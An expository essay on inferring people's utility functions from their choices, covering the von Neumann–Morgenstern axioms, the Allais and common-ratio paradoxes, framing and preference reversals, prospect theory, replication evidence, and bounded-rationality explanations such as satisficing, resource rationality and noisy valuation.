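# Bounded rationality, reflection and the inference of human preferences from inconsistent choices

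## Expected utility, choice data and two ways of deciding

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a rational person chooses among options whose outcomes are uncertain. The person assigns a number to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists also use the theory in reverse, working out a person's numbers from enough of their choices. This works only if the choices are consistent, and decades of experiments show that they often aren't. What someone picks in a second can also differ from what they would pick after an hour's thought.

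Expected utility theory grew out of Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century proposal to value a gamble at its average payout. The philosopher Lara Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150, although both average $100, and that this preference doesn't seem irrational. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli addressed the problem by averaging the "utility" of a person's total wealth instead, because he thought each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. He used one formula, the logarithm, for everybody. The modern theory gives each person their own utility scale, which raises the problem of finding it, since few people could report it by looking inward.

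### Lotteries, preferences and the four axioms

A lottery is an option with one or more possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. A 30% chance of $50 and otherwise nothing is a lottery, and so is a sure $20, which has one outcome with probability 1. A preference is a comparison between two lotteries. A ≽ B means that a person regards A as at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that they strictly prefer A, and A ~ B means that they are indifferent. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an expected utility maximiser ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of these numbers.

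In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences allow such a scale. In the axioms below, pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A and C may themselves be lotteries.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
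- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

How plausible completeness is depends on what one means by a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes economists who equate preference with choice from the larger number of philosophers who regard it as a judgement that explains choice. If preference is choice, completeness follows almost automatically, because a person facing two options must end up with one of them. But if preference is a judgement, a person may not have one on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

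The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C back for A ends up with what they started with, minus the dollar. Continuity seems wrong to some people when one of the outcomes is death. They say they would accept no chance of dying for $10, but they accept a small one when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

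Independence is the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two a person prefers. If someone prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Oslo, they should also prefer the coin toss "heads Rome, tails stay at home" to "heads Oslo, tails stay at home", whatever they think of staying at home. The statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is the counterpart for events without given probabilities. If two acts lead to the same result when it rains, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it doesn't.

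Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem. For a finite set of outcomes, and treating a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where a lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has

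EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The proof constructs u by first assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each outcome x in between has some probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility u(x) is that p. By independence, every outcome in a lottery can be replaced with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility. Because the person prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, expected utility ranks all lotteries in the person's order of preference.

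This last step needs independence in its "if and only if" form. Yildiz (2014) uses that form in *Microeconomic Theory III*, but other authors state independence in one direction only. A person who cares whether a prize is possible at all, but is indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of it, satisfies the one-way version and the other three axioms, yet no utility function fits their preferences.

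The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. If u represents a person's preferences, then so does k·u + m, for any positive k and any m, and no other function does. Utility in this sense has no natural zero or unit, much like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the theorem provides no way to compare one person's 0.5 with another's. It does determine the relative size of the gaps between outcomes, which a ranking alone doesn't. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why the gaps matter. A walker faces a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the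 umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. So an observer who knows only how someone ranks sure outcomes can't predict what that person will do under risk.

### From choices to a utility function, and where the inference breaks

Suppose an observer wants to know one person's utility for sums between $0 and $100. The observer sets u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, as the theorem allows, and then offers a 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing, against various sure amounts. The person takes a sure $60 over the lottery and takes the lottery over a sure $20. The observer narrows the range until the person has no preference either way, at $40 say. Economists call $40 the certainty equivalent of the lottery. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

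u($40) = 0.5 × u($100) + 0.5 × u($0) = 0.5.

More questions give more points on the curve. If the person values an even chance of $40 or nothing at $17, then u($17) = 0.25. If they value an even chance of $40 or $100 at $66, then u($66) = 0.75. The observer can now test the answers against each other. An even chance of $17 or $66 also has an expected utility of 0.5, so the person should value it at exactly $40.

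Another test holds the sure outcome fixed and varies the odds of the lottery. Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, measured utility this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The person in the money example, if asked what chance of $100 is as good as a sure $40, should answer 50%.

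Now the observer rewords the question without changing the possible final sums or the odds. The person first receives $100, then must either give back a fixed part of it or toss a coin and, on tails, give back everything. This time the person is indifferent when the fixed repayment is $40, which leaves them with $60. The same arithmetic gives u($60) = 0.5. But the earlier answer gave u($40) = 0.5, and the person would certainly rather have $60 than $40.

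The arithmetic is correct both times. The mistake comes earlier, when the observer treats each answer as a fact about the lottery. In the theorem, a lottery consists only of outcomes and probabilities, so the notation can't represent a person who values the same lottery at $40 under one description and $60 under another. If the observer pools the two answers, they violate transitivity: $40 ~ lottery and lottery ~ $60, yet $60 ≻ $40. The failed assumption is usually called invariance, and it isn't listed among the four axioms because stating them in terms of lotteries already assumes it.

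The numbers here are invented, but real answers shift in a similar way. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, his Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2002) describes a gamble that few people accept, with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. When people instead estimate their total wealth, W, and choose between owning W for certain and an even chance of owning W − $100 or W + $150, they mildly favour the gamble. This second result comes from informal experiments, and Kahneman says that nobody has systematically studied choices put in terms of wealth, so the evidence supports the direction of the shift better than its size.

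Psychologists call wording of this kind a frame, meaning a feature of how options are presented that changes neither the outcomes nor their probabilities. The definition depends on a judgement about when two problems are the same, and there is no general test for that. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky avoided this problem by counting only pairs of problems that the decision makers, on reflection, consider effectively identical. An observer who has only the two answers could not apply this standard. The wording may have swayed the person, or the person may dislike handing money back and the observer may have left that out of the list of outcomes.

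A violation here is a set of choices that breaks an axiom, whether or not the chooser regards it as an error. A mistake is a choice the chooser would withdraw on understanding what it implies. Once the observer has settled on a description of the options, they can find violations by checking choices against axioms, as much of the experimental work on expected utility does. To find mistakes, the observer must also learn what the chooser thinks once the implications are plain. Many people violate the independence axiom when they face the choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, and see nothing wrong with what they chose.

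### Implicit and reflective choice

Expected utility theory, taken literally, makes no allowance for the cost of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that Savage himself recognized this problem. A person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the chooser's limited knowledge and computing power. A boundedly rational person might, for instance, accept the first option that is good enough.

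People have limited time and attention, so they do not examine every choice. An implicit choice comes from a fast, habitual or cached valuation (one stored from earlier occasions and reused), and the person does not examine the reasons for it. A reflective choice is one the person makes or confirms after deliberately considering its consequences and how it fits with their other choices. Psychologists have theories about the fast and slow thinking behind the two, but the terms only describe how a choice came about. They do not imply that it was good or bad, since a person can think for a long time and still choose foolishly.

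Kahneman cites the psychologist Gary Klein's work on experienced captains of firefighting companies, who rarely choose between options under pressure because usually only one comes to mind. An observer who writes that a captain preferred entering by the roof to entering by the door is recording a comparison that the captain probably never made. The theorem takes comparisons as its data, so if implicit choices are not comparisons, the observer needs a reason to treat them as if they were.

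### Three things called "what the person wants"

Someone who asks what a person wants may be asking for a summary of that person's choices, which economists call revealed preference. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that "rationalize" an agent's observed actions, and contrasts them with "normative preferences", which represent the agent's actual interests. "Interests" can cover both what the person endorses on reflection and what is good for them, and these also need to be distinguished.

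*Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* describes someone who decides to have a cigarette and would be better off without it. If this smoker also wishes, on reflection, to have quit, the choice conflicts with both their reflective preference and their welfare. A parent who dies to save a child, and would choose the same after any amount of thought, follows their reflective preference at the expense of their own welfare. The economist Amartya Sen had such commitments in mind when he suggested describing each person by several rankings, one for narrow self-interest, another that adds sympathy for others, and a further one for commitments that may go against both. An overworked student who firmly believes she ought to study all night, but goes to bed instead, may be better off than if she had followed her considered opinion.

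In some situations choices are an especially poor guide to interests. Beshears and colleagues list passive choice (such as staying with a default), complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose effects are spread over time. Saving for retirement, one of their examples, can involve all of these.

Jeremy Bentham meant pleasure by "utility", most decision theorists today mean preference, and the philosopher John Broome interprets it as objective betterness. The expected utility formula works the same way for all three. Philosophers also disagree about whether preferences define a person's utility function or are merely the means of discovering it, two positions that Buchak distinguishes. This disagreement becomes important when choices are inconsistent. If preferences define utility, a person whose preferences fit no utility function does not have one, and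 further observation won't reveal one. If utility is something psychologically real that exists apart from preferences, such as strength of desire, inconsistent choices are distorted evidence about it, and an observer who understood the distortion might still be able to infer the person's utility.

If a person's choices are perfectly consistent, an observer can recover a utility function that summarises them, up to its scale and zero point. The observer would still need some further reason to think that the person endorses those choices or benefits from them. Actual people are not perfectly consistent, and many of their choices are implicit. Can an observer infer a utility function from their behaviour, or what they endorse, or what benefits them, and what added assumptions would each inference need?

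## Choice patterns that no single utility function fits

Almost any single choice under risk fits some utility function. Someone who refuses a favourable bet may care little about extra money, and someone who buys lottery tickets may care a great deal about being rich. Showing that a person's choices fit no utility function requires two or more choices that contradict each other whatever utilities the person assigns to the outcomes, and researchers have found several such sets.

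### The Allais problem

Allais published his questions in 1953 as a thought experiment. The sums are in francs of the time, when 100 million francs were worth roughly $285,000. The reader first chooses between A and B:

- A: 100 million for certain.
- B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

Then the reader chooses between C and D:

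- C: 100 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing.
- D: 500 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A, because they see no reason to risk a certain fortune. They also choose D, because 10% and 11% feel much the same and the prize is five times larger. Write u(100) and u(500) for the utilities of the two prizes and set u(0) = 0. Choosing A over B then means

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), and therefore 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500).

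Choosing D over C means

0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100).

So 0.11u(100) must be both larger and smaller than 0.10u(500). No values of u(100) and u(500) can satisfy both conditions, even if the person is extremely cautious or indifferent to large sums.

These choices break independence. Each option combines an 11% chance of one thing with an 89% chance of another. The 11% part is 100 million for certain in A and C, and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million in B and D. The 89% part, called the common consequence, is 100 million in both A and B and nothing in both C and D, so it should not affect either choice. Savage himself chose A and D at first, and later revised his answer.

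An observer can keep a single utility function by redescribing an outcome. Ending up with nothing may be worse after turning down a certain fortune than it is otherwise. If so, B contains a bad outcome that D doesn't, and the inequalities are compatible. But an observer who may split outcomes whenever choices conflict can fit a utility function to any set of choices, so the observer needs some evidence that the person really feels the difference.

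### The common-ratio effect

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper *Prospect Theory* made a simpler problem famous. Of their respondents, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. Yet 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The majority answers imply

u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000) and 0.25u(3,000) < 0.20u(4,000).

Multiplying the right-hand inequality by four gives u(3,000) < 0.80u(4,000), which contradicts the other inequality. The experimenters only divided both winning probabilities by four, which is the same as mixing each original option with a 75% chance of nothing, so a change of preference again violates independence.

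If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them (80 + 65 − 100) must have given both majority answers, and so were inconsistent. If different people answered each question, the majorities could conflict without any individual being inconsistent.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a different kind of conflict in 1971. They paired a bet with a high chance of a modest win with a bet that offered a low chance of a larger one. A pair of this type gives the flavour:

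- Safe bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Given a safe bet and a long shot that are both worth about $3.85 on average, many people choose the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this every time they chose the safe bet.

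If a selling price is the sum that a person finds exactly as good as the bet, the answers form a circle. Suppose the prices are $4.50 for the long shot and $3.75 for the safe bet. Then

safe bet ≻ long shot ~ $4.50 ≻ $3.75 ~ safe bet.

To fit these choices, a utility function would have to rank the safe bet above itself. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that the effect would disappear under proper economic controls, including real payment, but it persisted.

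The circle may arise because people have intransitive preferences, or because one of the two tasks fails to measure preference. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later favoured the measurement explanation for most reversals. They found that people overprice the long shot, probably because a question about money draws their attention to the size of the prize. The payment method can also affect the stated prices. Experimenters often draw a random offer, buy the bet if the offer exceeds the stated price, and otherwise let the person play it. Under this method, an expected utility maximiser does best by stating their true price, but someone who violates independence may not. An observer who measures utility with certainty equivalents, as in the $40 example above, assumes that prices and choices reveal the same preferences.

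### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the sure option. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this second group, only 22% took the sure option.

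The two versions describe the same numbers of survivors with the same probabilities. If u(n) is the utility of n survivors, the majority answers require u(200) to be both above and below (1/3)u(600) + (2/3)u(0). Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, at least half of all respondents would have chosen differently in the other version, since the share taking the sure option differed by 50 percentage points between the two.

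Some respondents might have understood "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure option better in that version. If they did not, their choices show the same failure of invariance as the repayment example.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to describe choices like these, without claiming that they are rational. The theory replaces utility with a value function, v, defined over gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. The function flattens in both directions, so the second $100 won or lost matters less than the first, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, losing $100 outweighs winning $150, which would explain why most people refuse an even chance of the two.

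A weighting function, w, converts each probability into a decision weight. It overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. A lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the value w(p) × v(x).

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, simulate choices with a standard version of these functions. For gains, they set

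v(x) = x^0.8 and w(p) = p^0.7 / (p^0.7 + (1 − p)^0.7)^(1/0.7).

A 50% chance of $30 is worth 6.95 to the person, because the prize has a value of 30^0.8 = 15.19 and the probability has a weight of 0.457. A sure $12 is worth 12^0.8 = 7.30, so the person takes the $12. If both probabilities are divided by five, a 20% chance of $12 is worth 0.256 × 7.30 = 1.87 and a 10% chance of $30 is worth 0.168 × 15.19 = 2.55, so the person switches to the larger prize. This switch is called the common-ratio effect. An expected utility maximiser with the same curve for money would choose the chance of $30 both times.

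The switch comes entirely from the weighting function w. Halving a probability from 100% to 50% reduces its weight to 46% of what it was, but halving it from 20% to 10% reduces the weight only to 66%.

The same weights allow the Allais choices. Under expected utility, choosing A requires 500 million to be worth less than 1.1 times as much as 100 million, and choosing D requires it to be worth more than 1.1 times as much. With these weights and the 1979 formula, which adds up the weighted values of the separate prizes, A requires a ratio below about 1.37 and D a ratio above about 1.06. Anyone whose ratio lies in between will choose both. The value of money would still have to level off sharply at such sums to give a ratio in that range, since x^0.8 would make the larger prize worth 3.6 times as much.

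In the disease problem, the predicted choice depends on the reference point. When the outcomes are described as gains, saving 200 people for certain has 0.42 of the value of saving 600, and the gamble has only 0.35. When they are described as losses, 400 certain deaths are 0.72 as bad as 600, and the gamble is only 0.57 as bad. The functions therefore predict the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses, if curves meant for money also apply to lives.

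Prospect theory doesn't explain the reversals between choosing and pricing so easily. Once the reference point is fixed, each bet has a single value, so people should both set a higher price on the bet they value more and choose it over the other. To explain a reversal, the theorist must also assume that being asked to sell a bet changes the reference point, or that people weigh money differently when their answer is an amount of money.

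### How well the patterns hold up

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) reported the largest direct test of the 1979 results in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*. They gave 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, updating only the currencies. Kahneman and Tversky had drawn their conclusions from contrasts between pairs of questions, and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated in the pooled data, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The claim that people who avoid risk over gains seek it over losses had the weakest support, holding in 73% of the tests across countries. The certainty and framing effects replicated in all 19 countries.

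Ruggeri and colleagues also calculate that prospect theory can account for 91% of the paired answers and expected utility for 44%. The 91% includes the 44%, because they count every pair that fits expected utility as fitting prospect theory too. The more informative figure is the 47% of pairs that violated expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts. The remaining 9% fitted neither theory.

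Because the study reused the original questions, it couldn't show whether other amounts and probabilities would give the same results. In the Allais problem, other amounts and probabilities often give different results. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter states the probabilities directly rather than in stages. The table lists some of these experiments, with top prizes converted to 2010 dollars. The first two rows are by John Conlisk, the next three by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, and the last by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues.

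| Design | People | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prize $8.8 million, hypothetical | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| The same, presented in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Top prize $5.7 million, hypothetical, students in a laboratory | 70 | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Top prize $28, hypothetical, students in a laboratory | 79 | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Top prize $28, real, students in a laboratory | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
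| Top prize $23, real, near-even division of probability | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

In Allais's version, moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing, so C and D have similar chances of winning. In the last row, Baillon and colleagues moved 45 points and divided them almost equally, with 20 going to the top prize and 25 to winning nothing. More than half of the participants violated independence in the opposite direction, choosing the gamble over the sure sum but the safer option when neither was certain. The experiment therefore counts against expected utility as much as Conlisk's does, but also against the idea that people simply overvalue certainty.

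Huck and Müller's small-stakes results fit expected utility theory better. More than nine in ten of their students made consistent choices when the top prize was $28. Expected utility is therefore a reasonable assumption when inferring a utility function for small sums, but these results are weak evidence that people would choose consistently when a house or a pension is at stake.

The common-ratio effect also depends on experimental design. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, examined 143 designs with 14,909 observations. The effect was more likely when the experimenter scaled the probabilities down by a large factor and when the two prizes were close in size.

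### Violations and random inconsistency

People often answer the same question differently when asked it twice, even a short time apart, so some apparent violations must be accidents. One check is to compare how often the two inconsistent pairs, "A and D" and "B and C", occur. If a person prefers A and C but slips equally often in both questions, the two pairs will be equally common. A large imbalance suggests that slips are not the only cause.

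Blavatskyy and colleagues include results from Michael Birnbaum and colleagues, who asked the same 54 people Allais-type questions in four rounds. With one set of lotteries, between 13% and 17% of people chose A and D in each round, and no more than 4% chose B and C. With another set, more people violated independence overall, but A and D was the more common violation in two rounds and B and C in the other two. The imbalance in the first set looks systematic, but the imbalances in the second could easily be chance.

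Even a steady imbalance between a pattern and its reverse can come from random slips, because slips may be more common in one question than in the other. Suppose someone follows the logit choice rule, under which the odds of choosing the better option grow exponentially with the difference in utility. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, this person picks the sure 3,000 four times out of five, so the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility difference by four, which reduces the odds to the fourth root of 4, about 1.41 to 1. The person now picks the 3,000 option only 59% of the time. They will therefore show the common-ratio pattern 33% of the time and its reverse 12% of the time, although their utility function never changes. Asking each question twice would reveal the randomness, since they would contradict their earlier answer to the scaled-down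 question about half the time.

To address this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) measured valuations in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. Applied to the classic problem, their method is to ask people which sure sum m is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and which sum m′, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility requires u(m) = 0.80u(4,000) and 0.25u(m′) = 0.20u(4,000), so m and m′ must be equal. Someone who really gives extra weight to certainty should state a larger m′ than m. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two in this direction.

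Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute the method because a curved utility function converts noise in a person's sense of utility into money, which distorts the average valuation. They prove that, with suitable noise and enough risk aversion, an expected utility maximiser could produce any pair of average valuations. They prefer to test whether the majority choice flips. Noise like that in the logit example pulls the share choosing an option towards 50% but never past it, so it can't explain why only 35% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the scaled-down 3,000 when 80% had taken a sure 3,000. By this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the choice experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, each occurs 10% of the time.

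A mixed population can still appear to flip its preference even if everyone in it has a stable utility function. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both questions, and the rest prefer the riskier one. If the first group always choose what they prefer when a sure sum is available but choose at random when it isn't, and the others always choose what they prefer, support for the safer option falls from two thirds to one third. But a test that allows for every such possibility will hardly ever detect a violation. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a noisy population with the prospect theory preferences used above, this lenient standard rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 runs, and the majority standard rejected it in 9,727. The disagreement is largely over how much noise to assume before calling a pattern a preference, and data on group choices alone can't settle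 that.

The effect also doesn't occur with every set of options. In a further simulation with slightly different parameters, only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities made a prospect theory chooser switch. In the others, one option was too attractive for the weighting to change the choice.

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of probabilities, and linked the two Allais-type problems by using the same prizes in both. One set of problems starts with a choice between a sure $27 and a 90% chance of $35. Dividing both chances by ten gives a common-ratio problem. The common-consequence problem replaces the 90% gamble with one that pays $27 with a 90% chance, $35 with a 9% chance, and otherwise nothing.

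Both effects appeared near the classic probabilities. Over much of the rest of the range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect was strongly reversed. People also tended to prefer mixtures of a sure sum and a gamble to either one alone, which expected utility rules out. Prospect theory in its usual forms doesn't predict this combination of results. People also differed widely from one another. The most common individual pattern accounted for only 15% of observations, and McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations reflects differences in preference and the rest is noise. An observer who fitted a weighting function to the classic problems and applied it to everyone would often predict violations in the wrong direction, and would predict violations that many people don't commit.

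## How limits on computation and attention distort valuation

Prospect theory's curves fit many of these choices, but they don't explain how people come to make them. One explanation is that someone can have a single, stable utility function and still choose inconsistently, because finding the best option takes time, attention and calculation.

### Stopping at the first option that is good enough

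Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a chooser who examines options one at a time and stops at the first that reaches an aspiration level, the boundary between a satisfactory result and an unsatisfactory one. The chooser compares each option with this level instead of with the other options. Simon later named this procedure satisficing.

Suppose a tenant's utilities for flats on Ash Street, Birch Street and Cedar Street are 60, 75 and 90, and their aspiration level is 70. If they view the flats in alphabetical order, they reject Ash, take Birch and never see Cedar. If they view them in reverse order, they take Cedar. An observer who knows which flats were on the list but not the order of viewing will conclude that the tenant prefers Birch to Cedar on one occasion and Cedar to Birch on the other.

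Satisficing can also produce a cycle. If the aspiration level falls to 50, all three flats are good enough, and the tenant takes whichever they see first. A letting agent who offers Ash and then Birch, Birch and then Cedar, and Cedar and then Ash will record

Ash ≻ Birch ≻ Cedar ≻ Ash,

which violates transitivity, although the tenant's utilities never changed.

Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both more than satisfactory. Any sensible seller would take the $25,000 if both offers were available at once, but offers tend to arrive one by one and lapse, so the seller must decide about the $16,000 without knowing whether the $25,000 will ever come.

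An observer who knows the search order can learn something about a satisficer's preferences. If a tenant rejects the flat Ash and then takes Birch, Ash must be below the tenant's aspiration level and Birch must reach it. The observer learns nothing about Cedar, which the tenant never viewed, or about how much better Birch is than Ash. These inferences assume a fixed aspiration level, but Simon expected it to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A tenant may well accept in the fifth week a flat they rejected in the first.

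### Choosing how much to think

Where should the aspiration level be? Suppose that a flat's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, that there are always more flats to see, and that each viewing costs the tenant 2 units of utility. If they already have a flat worth r, the next one has a (100 − r)/100 chance of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (100 − r)/2. One more viewing therefore gains

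(100 − r)² / 200

on average. This equals the cost of 2 when r = 80, so the tenant should stop at the first flat worth 80 or more. For a busier tenant, whose viewings cost 8 units each, the best stopping point is 60. The two tenants may have identical utilities for flats and choose differently.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply this reasoning to thinking in general. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat a mental procedure as something a person could select from the procedures their brain can run. In simplified form, the resource-rational procedure h is the one that maximises

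E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h],

where the cost includes time and mental effort. Suppose a quick glance at two phone contracts picks the better one 75% of the time, a full calculation always picks it, and the calculation costs $5 worth of effort. Calculating raises the chance of the better contract by 25 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if the contracts differ by more than $20. Someone who follows this policy will make many inconsistent choices between similar contracts and few between very different ones.

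Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given observation, so Lieder and Griffiths narrow the candidates by asking which mechanism would make the best use of limited resources. They also hope to reconcile people's impressive cognitive skills with their apparent irrationality, since a procedure that works well across most of a person's life can fail badly on an experimenter's question.

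Finding the best procedure is a hard calculation, often harder than the original problem. The theory does not require people to do it, because they could arrive at good procedures through habit, learning or evolution, but that claim needs evidence. A more serious worry is that a theorist who can freely choose the penalties for computation and attention can make almost any behaviour look optimal, much as an observer can reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility by distinguishing outcomes more finely. The theory is testable only when theorists estimate the penalties from something other than the choices it explains, such as response times, or when it correctly predicts how behaviour changes as the stakes rise.

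Resource rationality also complicates the idea of a mistake. The tenant who took Birch would swap it for Cedar on learning that Cedar was available, so they would withdraw the choice, but they might still search the same way next time.

### Noisy valuation

Limits on precision can distort a choice even when a person looks at every option. Someone who reads "10%" knows the numeral exactly, but may have only a rough sense of how much a 10% chance should count for. Let x be the true quantity and r the person's impression of it, which equals x plus a random error with variance v. Past experience also gives them a prior, an expectation about such quantities before they look, with mean m and variance s². They can combine the two by giving a weight a to the impression and the rest to the prior mean:

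estimate = a·r + (1 − a)·m.

The expected squared error of this estimate is a²v + (1 − a)²s², which is smallest when

a = s² / (s² + v).

The noisier the impression, the more a person should rely on the prior. Over many impressions of the same x, the errors in r cancel out and the average estimate is a·x + (1 − a)·m, which lies between the true value x and the prior mean m.

With a weight of 0.7 and a prior mean of 0.5, a probability of 0.10 becomes 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, and a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A person who values money at face value will then price a 10% chance of $25 at $5.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $19.50 instead of $22.50. If the $25 is a loss, they will pay up to $5.50 to avoid a 10% chance of it and up to $19.50 to avoid a 90% chance. They seem to like risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to dislike it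 in the other two cases. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern, and economists usually attribute it to a probability weighting function like the one in prospect theory.

The same person can also show the common-ratio effect. Suppose they perceive certainty without noise but pull every other probability towards 0.5 as above. An 80% chance of 4,000 pounds then feels like a 71% chance, worth 2,840, so they take a sure 3,000 instead. When the experimenter divides both probabilities by four, the 25% chance of 3,000 feels like 32.5% and is worth 975, while the 20% chance of 4,000 feels like 29% and is worth 1,160, so they switch to the larger prize. Without noise they would have chosen the 4,000 both times, because 0.80 × 4,000 is 3,200, which is more than 3,000, and dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which option is worth more.

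We can test this account against a fixed weighting function, because under this account the distortion should change with the circumstances. If the person is tired or rushed and the weight on their impression drops to 0.4, they will judge a probability of 0.10 to be 0.34. If they have spent the morning dealing with unlikely events and their prior mean has moved to 0.10, they will judge a 10% chance correctly and badly underestimate a 90% one.

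Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford published a model of this kind in 2021. In 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber published a study of cognitive uncertainty, their term for a person's own doubt about whether their choice was the best one. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, counts both among the studies that link departures from expected value to inconsistent answers. Enke and Graeber also deliberately made problems harder. They concluded that probability weighting and errors in forming expectations and updating beliefs all arise in large part because people respond too weakly to numbers they are unsure how to use.

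These results are stronger evidence that imprecision matters than that this particular formula is right. The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy showed in 2007 that noise alone will produce the fourfold pattern if people keep their answers within the range of the prizes. An estimate for a 10% chance of $25 can be up to $22.50 too high but at most $2.50 too low, so the errors don't cancel. Other theorists derive the same pattern by assuming that people focus too much on whichever outcome stands out.

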